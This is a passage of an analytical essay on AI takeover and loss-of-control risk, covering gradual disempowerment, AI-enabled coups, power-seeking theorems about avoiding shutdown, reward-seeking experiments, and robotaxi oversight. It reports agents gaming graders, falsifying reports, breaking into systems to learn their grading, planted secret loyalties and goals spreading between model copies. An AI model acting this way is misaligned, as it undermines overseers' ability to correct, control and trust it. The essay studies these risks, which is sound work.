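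The payments in the example also illustrate what Kulveit and colleagues call "shifting the burden". Redistribution solves the economic problem by making people more dependent on the government at a time when it needs them less.

### Collapse by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some event causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

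Her illustration is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, mass surveillance has eroded trust in government, and household devices have given criminals millions of ways into computer networks. None of these problems is fatal, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer believe official information start to riot, and governments, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into wars.

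One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread globally, but economies recovered, so it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent.

In the scenario *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, people lose influence over their institutions without a collapse, and those institutions may run more smoothly than ever. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) still groups gradual disempowerment with accumulating disruptions as "gradual loss of control", which it describes as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event.

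*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people lose power. This is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario, because a society with failing electricity grids and bankrupt companies would struggle to keep building data centres. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the economy that replaces people also funds better AI.

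### How unreliable agents could make it worse

In *Will AI Harm Us?* (October 2026), the philosopher Gus Skorburg uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that the unreliability of present agents protects people from a sudden takeover but exposes them to the other danger. He points out that every takeover plan requires AI systems reliable enough to carry it out. An AI running a criminal enterprise, for example, would have to avoid getting caught for months or years. But an agent that completes a task 80% of the time will complete it four times in a row only 41% of the time. Skorburg therefore isn't very worried about a sudden takeover.

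Skorburg expects agents to become more reliable, mostly because people will rebuild work around them. Waymo did something like this by starting in suburban Phoenix, where the weather is sunny and the streets are new and regular. An insurance company could do it by replacing letters and phone calls with forms that agents process well. After ten years, the employees who knew how to judge an unusual claim would have left, and the company would struggle to go back to handling claims without agents. Skorburg thinks handovers like this, which people can't easily reverse, are the most plausible existential risk from AI.

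Skorburg argues more convincingly that unreliability protects against sudden takeover than that it adds to the danger of losing control slowly. Unreliable agents also give companies a reason not to delegate, and he reports that most companies in one study let their agents take only a few steps before a person intervenes. Unreliability adds to the slow danger only if organisations delegate anyway, or reorganise their work so thoroughly that they can't go back. The protection against sudden takeover is also temporary, as he accepts, because it disappears if a company makes its agents dependable.

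### When a few people keep control

AI could also shift power from most people to a few. In 2025, Tom Davidson and his colleagues at the research organisation Forethought warned of AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country.

Anyone attempting a coup today needs many people to help, or at least not to interfere. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways AI could change this. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone who helps build a widely used model could give it a secret loyalty that testers fail to find. Or a few people at an AI company or in a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons.

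In a coup carried out with AI agents, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the danger comes from rulers no longer needing ordinary people's cooperation. But a coup has a leader who intends it, and the leader's agents work as instructed. Better alignment could even make a coup easier if it only means that agents obey whoever is in charge. Citizens would lose control of their government to other people, who could still direct and stop the AI.

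The remedies also differ. Davidson and his colleagues want AI systems that refuse to help with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and rules that stop any one person from controlling the most capable models. But spreading access to those models widely would do little to stop millions of companies from each replacing their own staff.

The leader of such a coup might not stay in charge for long. After removing the officers and officials who could have refused orders, he would have few people left to check what the agents were doing. If the agents turned out to be misaligned, they would already have military power.

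### Property, votes and loyal agents

The most obvious objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would still own property. The worked example leaves out who owns the AI firms. If all citizens held equal shares, they would receive up to 1,680 billion a year in after-tax profits, and the government's 400 billion would matter much less.

Kulveit and colleagues agree that people might keep considerable wealth, but doubt that it would preserve their power. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is incomplete because the aristocrats' wealth was mostly in land, whereas somebody who owns a small part of every company also owns part of the new ones. Many aristocrats also remained comfortable, so the example supports a loss of influence much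 better than it supports the more extreme outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

Christiano's distinction between wealth on paper and control over resources is a better reply. Shareholders are entitled to direct a company, but if they can't understand its business, they will tend to approve whatever its agents recommend.

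People could also still vote. In the example, they could elect a government that raised the tax on AI firms from 30% to 40% and collected another 240 billion a year. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but give voters less influence. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says, and other AI systems would then carry out the new laws. The government would also have to worry about AI firms moving to countries with lower taxes.

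But people can take advice without losing authority. Ministers already rely on civil servants and lawyers who know far more than they do, and voters can still remove the ministers. An AI system that explained a bill honestly might make a parliament less dependent on lobbyists. Votes would lose their force only if the advice was slanted, nobody could check it, or the government could safely ignore an election result. The last is the most worrying because it depends on who controls the police and the army.

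The most serious objection is that loyal agents could help people use the power they still have. In a comment on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, wrote that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, he thought, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He therefore doubted that the partial loss of control in Christiano's first story would last.

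Christiano gave one possible reply in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He compared AI systems to employees who together become much more powerful than the people they work for. Their employers eventually can't undo the changes, because almost everybody doing anything in the world would oppose undoing them. But the comparison assumes the agents have preferences of their own and would act on them. Loyal agents would help undo the changes if people asked.

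Even if agents are loyal, people could still lose control by failing to cooperate, and the case has to rely on that failure. Suppose a saver asks her agent whether to move her pension to companies that keep human staff. The agent tells her honestly that the move would cost her 2% a year and that her choice alone would change nothing. She leaves the money where it is, and so do ten million other savers who got the same good advice. Countries face the same problem when each fears falling behind its rivals.

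Agents might also help with this by negotiating an agreement among the ten million savers under which nobody moves their money until enough others have promised to. Kulveit and colleagues list similar ideas as possible remedies, including AI delegates that represent people's interests and better tools for collective bargaining, but they don't think anyone has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Bargaining tools also help only people who still have something to bargain with, so people would have to use them before their labour, taxes and cooperation stopped mattering.

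### Whether to call it a takeover

A takeover, as defined earlier, requires AI systems to gain decisive power against people's will. People who delegate a job to an agent have agreed to it, so many such decisions don't add up to a takeover, even if nobody wanted the overall result. An accumulative collapse isn't a takeover either, because the AI systems could collapse along with everything else. A coup doesn't meet the definition because people, rather than AI systems, gain the power.

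Whether delegation has led to loss of control or takeover depends on what happens when people try to take the work back. If they can do so with reasonable effort and expense, they had never lost control. If they can't, for example because nobody remembers how to supply a city with food without the agents, they have lost control in the strict sense, although no AI system opposed them. If the agents stop them, it is a takeover, even though the agents got most of their power from people.

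In the second part of Christiano's story, training has accidentally favoured systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually come into conflict with people. He explained in the comments that, if alignment failed, he expected robots to take over soon after people lost the ability to steer, perhaps in about a year. He focused on the earlier period because he saw it as the last chance to prevent the takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence permanently without any such conflict.

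## Does long and varied work give agents goals of their own?

People can lose control to loyal agents by delegating too much, but a takeover requires agents with goals their users don't share. Drexler, Barak and Edelman expect an agent's goals to end with its task. Since they first argued this, tasks have become much longer and more varied, and some researchers think such work tends to give agents goals that remain after the task ends.

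### Wanting, judged by behaviour

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (November 2023), Nate Soares argued that an AI that became good at long projects would also start to behave as if it wanted things. He was answering people who asked when the researchers who had predicted goal-driven AI would admit that language models didn't seem to want much. Soares pointed out that the models of the time were also bad at long projects, such as new large-scale engineering or a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing, and he saw these as the same fact described in two ways.

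Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense. A system wants something, in his sense, if it keeps heading back towards the same target whatever obstacles it meets, whether or not it feels anything. He apologises for being vague, and says the point seems almost tautological to him.

A coding agent might be given three weeks to move a company's billing records to a new database. The documentation is wrong, so the agent works out the real format from old invoices. When a server it needs goes offline, it sets up a substitute. In the second week, tests show that thousands of bills are off by a cent, so it starts again with a different method. An agent that gave up at any of these points would be no use for the job. Then an engineer suspends the agent's access for a weekend of maintenance. This is also an obstacle, and an agent that is good at getting around obstacles still has to learn separately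 that it should work around a broken server but respect an engineer's decision.

Still, the job doesn't require the agent to care about billing, or anything else, in the fourth week. In the discussion of Soares's post, critics described a program that repeatedly asks a language model how to reach a target given the latest setbacks, then carries out the answers. The combined system keeps pursuing its target, so it wants something in the behaviourist sense, but a person set that target and can change it. Similarly, an employee who thinks only about today's work can help finish a ten-year project if a manager keeps assigning the next piece.

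Soares's defenders agreed that a system like this would be very safe, but said it still counted as wanting things. This defends the claim but makes it much less alarming. Soares also holds the stronger view that an AI good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably have goals, and that answering questions probably wouldn't be the main one. The link between persistence and skill can't establish this, because it leaves open which goal a system will pursue.

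Some evidence supports the weaker claim. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes small tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability, and compares the results with agents' scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. Scores on one adaptability test correlated with SWE-bench scores at 0.95. But better models may simply do well on both, and none of the tests measured what an agent does after it finishes its work.

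### Counting the outcomes an agent can reach

Mathematicians and philosophers have studied what follows from having a goal, whatever the goal is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states and a reward function gives each state a number. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

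Suppose an agent first chooses whether to let an engineer shut it down. If it does, it ends in the shutdown state. Otherwise, it can go on to end in state A, B or C. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four end states, and each state gets the highest value in six of them. Shutdown is therefore the best outcome in six assignments, and avoiding it is best in the other 18, or three-quarters. Even without any dislike of being off, the agent usually does better by avoiding shutdown, because three of the four end states can be reached only that way.

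Turner and colleagues' original theorem guarantees the result for only half of the assignments in a case like this. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises the guarantee to three-quarters. The share grows with the number of end states, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best option for Pac-Man.

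"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as roughly the best result an agent could get from its current state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the value of each end state is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 1/2 on average. The best of *n* end states is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so an agent that can still choose among three can expect 3/4, and therefore has more power than one that is about to be switched off. By the same measure, a robot in a corridor with three open doors has more power than a robot in a cupboard. The definition doesn't mention people, so an agent can seek power in this sense without seeking power over society.

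The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally. The 2022 paper relaxes this assumption to cover any decision-maker whose goals can be changed by changing its parameters. Critics have noted that the original proofs generally don't apply where chance affects the outcome or where the agent can undo its actions. Both exceptions apply to a trading agent, because prices are unpredictable and it can usually sell what it has bought.

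The larger difficulty is that "most" gives equal weight to every way of reassigning the rewards, while developers don't choose rewards at random. If, in 95% of cases, training gave the highest value to accepting shutdown when asked, an optimal agent would accept it in those cases, even if it had a million other options. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that an agent with an arbitrary goal will let people switch it off, but it doesn't estimate how often training will produce an agent that resists.

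### What rationality adds

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposes that an agent has random desires and pursues them rationally, then uses decision theory to work out which choices become more likely. He finds three biases. The first is towards leaving less to chance. For example, an agent that can have A, B or a coin toss between them will never strictly prefer the toss, whatever it wants. The second is towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected. The third is towards choices that leave more choices open later, which resembles Turner and colleagues' result.

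Gallow finds no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that rationality gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent isn't irrational to drop a goal, because it then no longer has that goal to fail at. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it doesn't tell a developer whether an agent that looks ahead will try to prevent a change to its goals.

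Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because which of two options gives an agent more power often depends on what the agent wants. Suppose a trading agent can have either a larger account or a faster connection to the exchange. Having both would clearly give it more power than having only the larger account. But if it can have only one, the account is more useful to an agent that makes a few large bets, and the connection to one that makes thousands of tiny trades.

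Tarsney makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such an agent could get whatever it wanted, so its particular goal would hardly affect whether it sought that power. If he is right, the theory predicts least about agents with small accounts and narrow permissions, and most about the agents that would be hardest to stop. Good behaviour by today's agents would then be only modest evidence about much more powerful ones.

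David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is more sceptical. His *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) criticises the formal results, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises the wider argument. He says the wider argument moves from a claim about goals to a claim about agents. Power might make a goal more likely to be achieved, but an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. An agent that wants higher sales and also wants to be honest with customers may turn down power that it could get only by lying. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that agents would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity as a means to their goals.

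Thorstad is right to point to this gap, but he overstates it when he writes that the agents would have to be "utterly unconcerned" with the consequences. An agent could care somewhat about people and still take power if it cared more about something else. Either way, the answer depends on what training makes agents care about, which no theorem about random goals can establish.

### Tasks that take people a week

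The most widely used measure of long work is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and security tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an agent on each task six times, then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

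An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that take people two hours, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

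Horizons have grown very fast. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR, where she now works, estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and her forecast already looked much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent, since going from five hours to forty takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that rate.

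How fast time horizons are growing is much more certain than how long they are. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was as wide as 5.3 to 66 hours because the older task set had too few hard tasks. Of the 31 tasks in that set that took eight hours or more, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours.

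Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a program can usually check the answer. For the November update, METR added tasks that need judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation that its own staff could use. Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", but the staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Faisal also reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal company data to calculate the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate. He put it at about nine minutes at Google DeepMind and 16 at OpenAI.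 Estimates extended from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

METR has had to clarify that a time horizon measures how much human work an agent can replace, not how long the agent can work alone, as people often assume. Agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. The measure also doesn't show how far ahead an agent's goals reach, because each task in the test has a defined end and the agent starts the next one afresh. The results support Soares to the extent that models have become much better at the persistent work he said they couldn't do, but they don't show whether the models have gained a purpose that continues between tasks.

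### Two copies of one model, with opposite beliefs

Researchers can test more directly for reward-seeking, one motive that training might produce. A reward-seeking model acts to get a high grade from whatever grades it, even when that conflicts with what users or developers want. Such a model is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, it behaves the same way as a model whose goal is to do good work.

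*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user's request conflicts with what a grader appears likely to reward. Someone asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt suggests that a grader will reward even numbers. The model reasons that it should therefore produce an even number, and answers 4.

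One such answer could come from confusion, and models may distrust claims they find in a prompt. So the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on different invented textbooks, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, which do the same job step by step. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each style appeared.

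Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%. The difference, 50 points, is the "grader gap". A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. Reading a lot about list comprehensions might make any model use them more, but this should affect both copies, so comparing them largely cancels it out.

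Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. The gaps stayed small when the researchers instead set users, developers and a fictional EU regulation against one another, so the model had become more responsive to graders in particular rather than more obedient in general.

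Python style is harmless, but the same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. In these tests, one copy of the model believed that graders reward finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other believed the opposite. The belief had little effect on the early version's honesty but a large effect on the late version's.

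The researchers checked the method on models whose motives they could be more confident of. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the largest gap always favoured the party that version had been trained to flatter. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Its gap on list comprehensions averaged 86 points, against 33 for the ordinary model.

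This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model aim more at satisfying its grader. But it comes from a single training run, before any safety training, of a model that OpenAI released in 2025, so it can't show how strong the tendency is in finished products. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. The result also casts some doubt on the more reassuring evidence. Barak sees little sign of models working towards hidden aims, but a reward-seeker would also score well on tests for such aims if it could tell it was being graded.

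### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post that uses a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start out rarer than the alternatives and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough.

An example with invented figures shows how that can happen. Suppose a model has a separate habit for each kind of task, such as copying a familiar pattern of code, and each habit starts with a weight of 1,000. It also has a general strategy, which is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. This strategy starts with a weight of 1. Each of 100 rounds of training adds 10% to the weight of every habit or strategy that works on that round's task.

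| Kinds of task | Rounds on each | Final weight of each habit | Final weight of general strategy | How often the model uses the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13.8 million | 13,781 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 117,391 | 13,781 | 11% |
| 5 | 20 | 6,727 | 13,781 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 2,594 | 13,781 | 84% |
| 100 | 1 | 1,100 | 13,781 | 93% |

Every round of training strengthens the general strategy, because it always works, but a habit grows stronger only when its own kind of task comes up. For the same number of rounds, varied training therefore strengthens each habit less and the general strategy just as much. Companies want agents that can handle any job, so they have a strong reason to vary their training.

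However, "do what the user asked" also works on every kind of task, and it would gain weight just as fast as reward-seeking if graders never made mistakes. Suppose that in 10 of the 100 rounds the grader rewards only an answer that looks good but isn't. Reward-seeking then gets ten extra increases, which together multiply its weight by about 2.6. If the sincere strategy started out three times as likely, it would still be more likely at the end. With 20 mistakes the factor would be 6.7, and reward-seeking would be more likely.

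So the outcome depends on how good the graders are and on what the model is like before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* focuses on that starting point, because traits that are common at the start get more chances to earn reward and so become even more common. Developers can influence the starting point, and they can also reward good traits directly. OpenAI reported in 2026 that the improvements from training models in traits such as truthfulness survived attempts to undermine them. Varied training doesn't make reward-seeking inevitable, but it does make careless grading more harmful.

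### From pleasing a grader to seeking power

The o3 results make the first step of Cotra's argument, that a model learns to do whatever earns the best grade, more believable. They provide much less evidence about the last step, in which the model takes control. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other aim, such as gaining influence later, and their test can't distinguish between the two.

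Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as a model that wants a high reward on the current episode, which is a single run of a task. Such a model has nothing to gain from having influence next month. To seek power in the way Carlsmith worries about, it would have to care about its rewards in many future episodes, or about something else that lasts. None of these experiments tested for such longer-term goals, so they don't support the inference from reward-seeking to takeover.

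Longer tasks, though, give an agent more opportunity to manipulate its score. An agent with five minutes to write a function can do little about its grader. An agent with a week could find passwords, read the grading software and use other people's computers to raise its score. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them, which is roughly what one would expect from this motive. A reward-seeker can therefore take access that nobody gave it without having any goal beyond the task, but it has no reason to keep that access once the task has been scored.

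A model that wants a high score might also be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give such a model what it wants as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. A high score costs a company almost nothing, and a model that already has one gains less by acting against its developers. This wouldn't work on a model that wanted as many resources as it could get.

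Another possibility is that learning to cheat changes a model's character more broadly, but experiments have had mixed results. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, to exploit flaws in a wide range of coding tasks. The cheating partly spread to other tasks, such as a chess test, but the models sometimes ignored obvious shortcuts and generally didn't try very hard. The researchers saw no extreme misalignment. Other researchers have found that models which learned to cheat on code became misaligned in unrelated ways, and that ordinary safety training then fixed their behaviour in chats but not in agentic work. This wider misalignment disappeared when the developers told the model during training that exploiting the flaws was acceptable, so how a model interprets its cheating seems to matter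 as well as the cheating itself.

The most plausible way for agents to gain lasting goals may be through their work after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers a deployment with many copies of a reward-seeking model. One copy might take up an ambitious long-term goal by chance, or because someone gave it a very ambitious task, or because it noticed that nobody was grading it and began to reflect on what else to aim for. It could then pass the goal to other copies through shared notes or a memory that persists between tasks, so the goal would have to arise only once. A company could block much of this route by clearing its agents' memories after each task and keeping their notes separate, but agents that remember past work are worth more to customers.

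## What self-driving cars and automated trading show

Robotaxis and trading programs can show what happens when useful systems work among the public for years, because they have long records in jobs where mistakes can kill people or lose a great deal of money. Training experiments can't show this, though they can suggest what goals an agent might pick up.

### The limits on a robotaxi

A robotaxi drives only within its operational design domain, meaning the area, road types, weather and hours its maker has declared it fit for. In California, the company must report this domain to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000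 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service.

When a self-driving car encounters something it can't interpret, it can request human help. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) distinguishes remote drivers, who drive the car from a distance, from remote assistants, who give it information or a new goal while the car drives itself. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, relies on remote assistants. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based response team could move a stopped car.

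Regulators can also order a recall, which for a robotaxi often means a software correction. In 2021 a test car from the company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign because rounding errors had shut down its driving software less than 2.5 seconds earlier. California took away the company's permit. Federal regulators recalled three cars but let them stay in use because Pony.ai had already corrected the code.

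Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Another driver had knocked her into the car's path. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. General Motors later stopped funding the service. Because Cruise needed permits to operate, the DMV could take its cars off the road, but it still depended on the company for honest evidence.

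### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

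Waymo counts every injury crash it must report to federal regulators, regardless of fault. It compares these with human drivers' crashes in police records from the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

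The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so a sober and attentive driver would do better than it. The 271 million miles are also too few to tell whether the cars prevent deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles, an average of only three or four deaths per 271 million miles. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

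The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, checked Waymo's record independently. Its researchers went through federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept the crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

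The reduction averaged 68% but varied widely between cities. It was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. It also considers the federal data too poor to monitor a large expansion.

Even with these limits, the record strongly supports Drexler's view that a system with a narrow task can be extremely useful. A Waymo car drives more safely than most people without needing any goal beyond completing the trip.

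### When hundreds of cars stop at once

Crash rates are weak evidence about failures that affect a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights there. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

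Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One person can support more than 40 cars only if few of them need help at the same moment. As a hypothetical example, suppose each request takes a minute and each car makes one an hour. The fleet then makes 50 requests a minute, which 70 assistants can handle. If a power cut leads 829 of the cars to ask every five minutes, the total rises to about 200 a minute, and the backlog grows by about 130 requests every minute.

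Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's filing to a state regulator. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, but in as many as 64 somebody had to fetch it. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked the way to the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it before more crews could get through.

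Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but complaints peaked between 6 and 8 pm. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on calls without getting an effective response and the mayor had to text Waymo before it dealt with the problem. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

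When one car can't handle a situation, stopping is usually the right response, but hundreds of stopped cars block the roads for other traffic and for one another. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that staff might have to move particular cars first so that the others can get out. That is difficult if the company's systems treat each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the worse possibility of an earthquake or a flood in which the cars also lose contact with their remote staff.

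Something similar happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, without a natural disaster. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis reportedly stopped in traffic, some of them on elevated roads, according to AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report from a hundred days later, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to the company's cloud servers, which triggered an instruction to stop in place. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the robotaxis, and one passenger waited nearly two hours on an elevated road. Police reported no injuries. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) notes that Baidu still hadn't published the cause by September.

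*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities resumed issuing new robotaxi permits in July, after stopping for several months. Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's suburbs in August. A draft national standard would require cars to cope on their own when they lose their connection or remote help. This addresses the cause directly, whereas hiring more remote assistants would not have helped cars that couldn't reach them.

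California's April 2026 rules require self-driving car companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can close an area electronically, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Companies also have to report cars that get stuck and whether several stopped together. Previously the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did because those penalties were so severe. It can now also limit the size of a fleet, or the places, speeds and weather in which the cars drive.

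In November 2026, California's DMV banned Waymo's cars from every freeway in the state. Three of the cars had entered a closed construction site on a freeway near San Francisco, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV imposed the ban because earlier corrections hadn't stopped the cars from entering construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the country, where it had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

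The ban fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that deployment gives institutions chances to impose conditions. It took effect within days of the decision, and the rest of the service could continue. It also shows a weakness of judging a system by its average record, because Waymo's 82% reduction excludes freeway driving.

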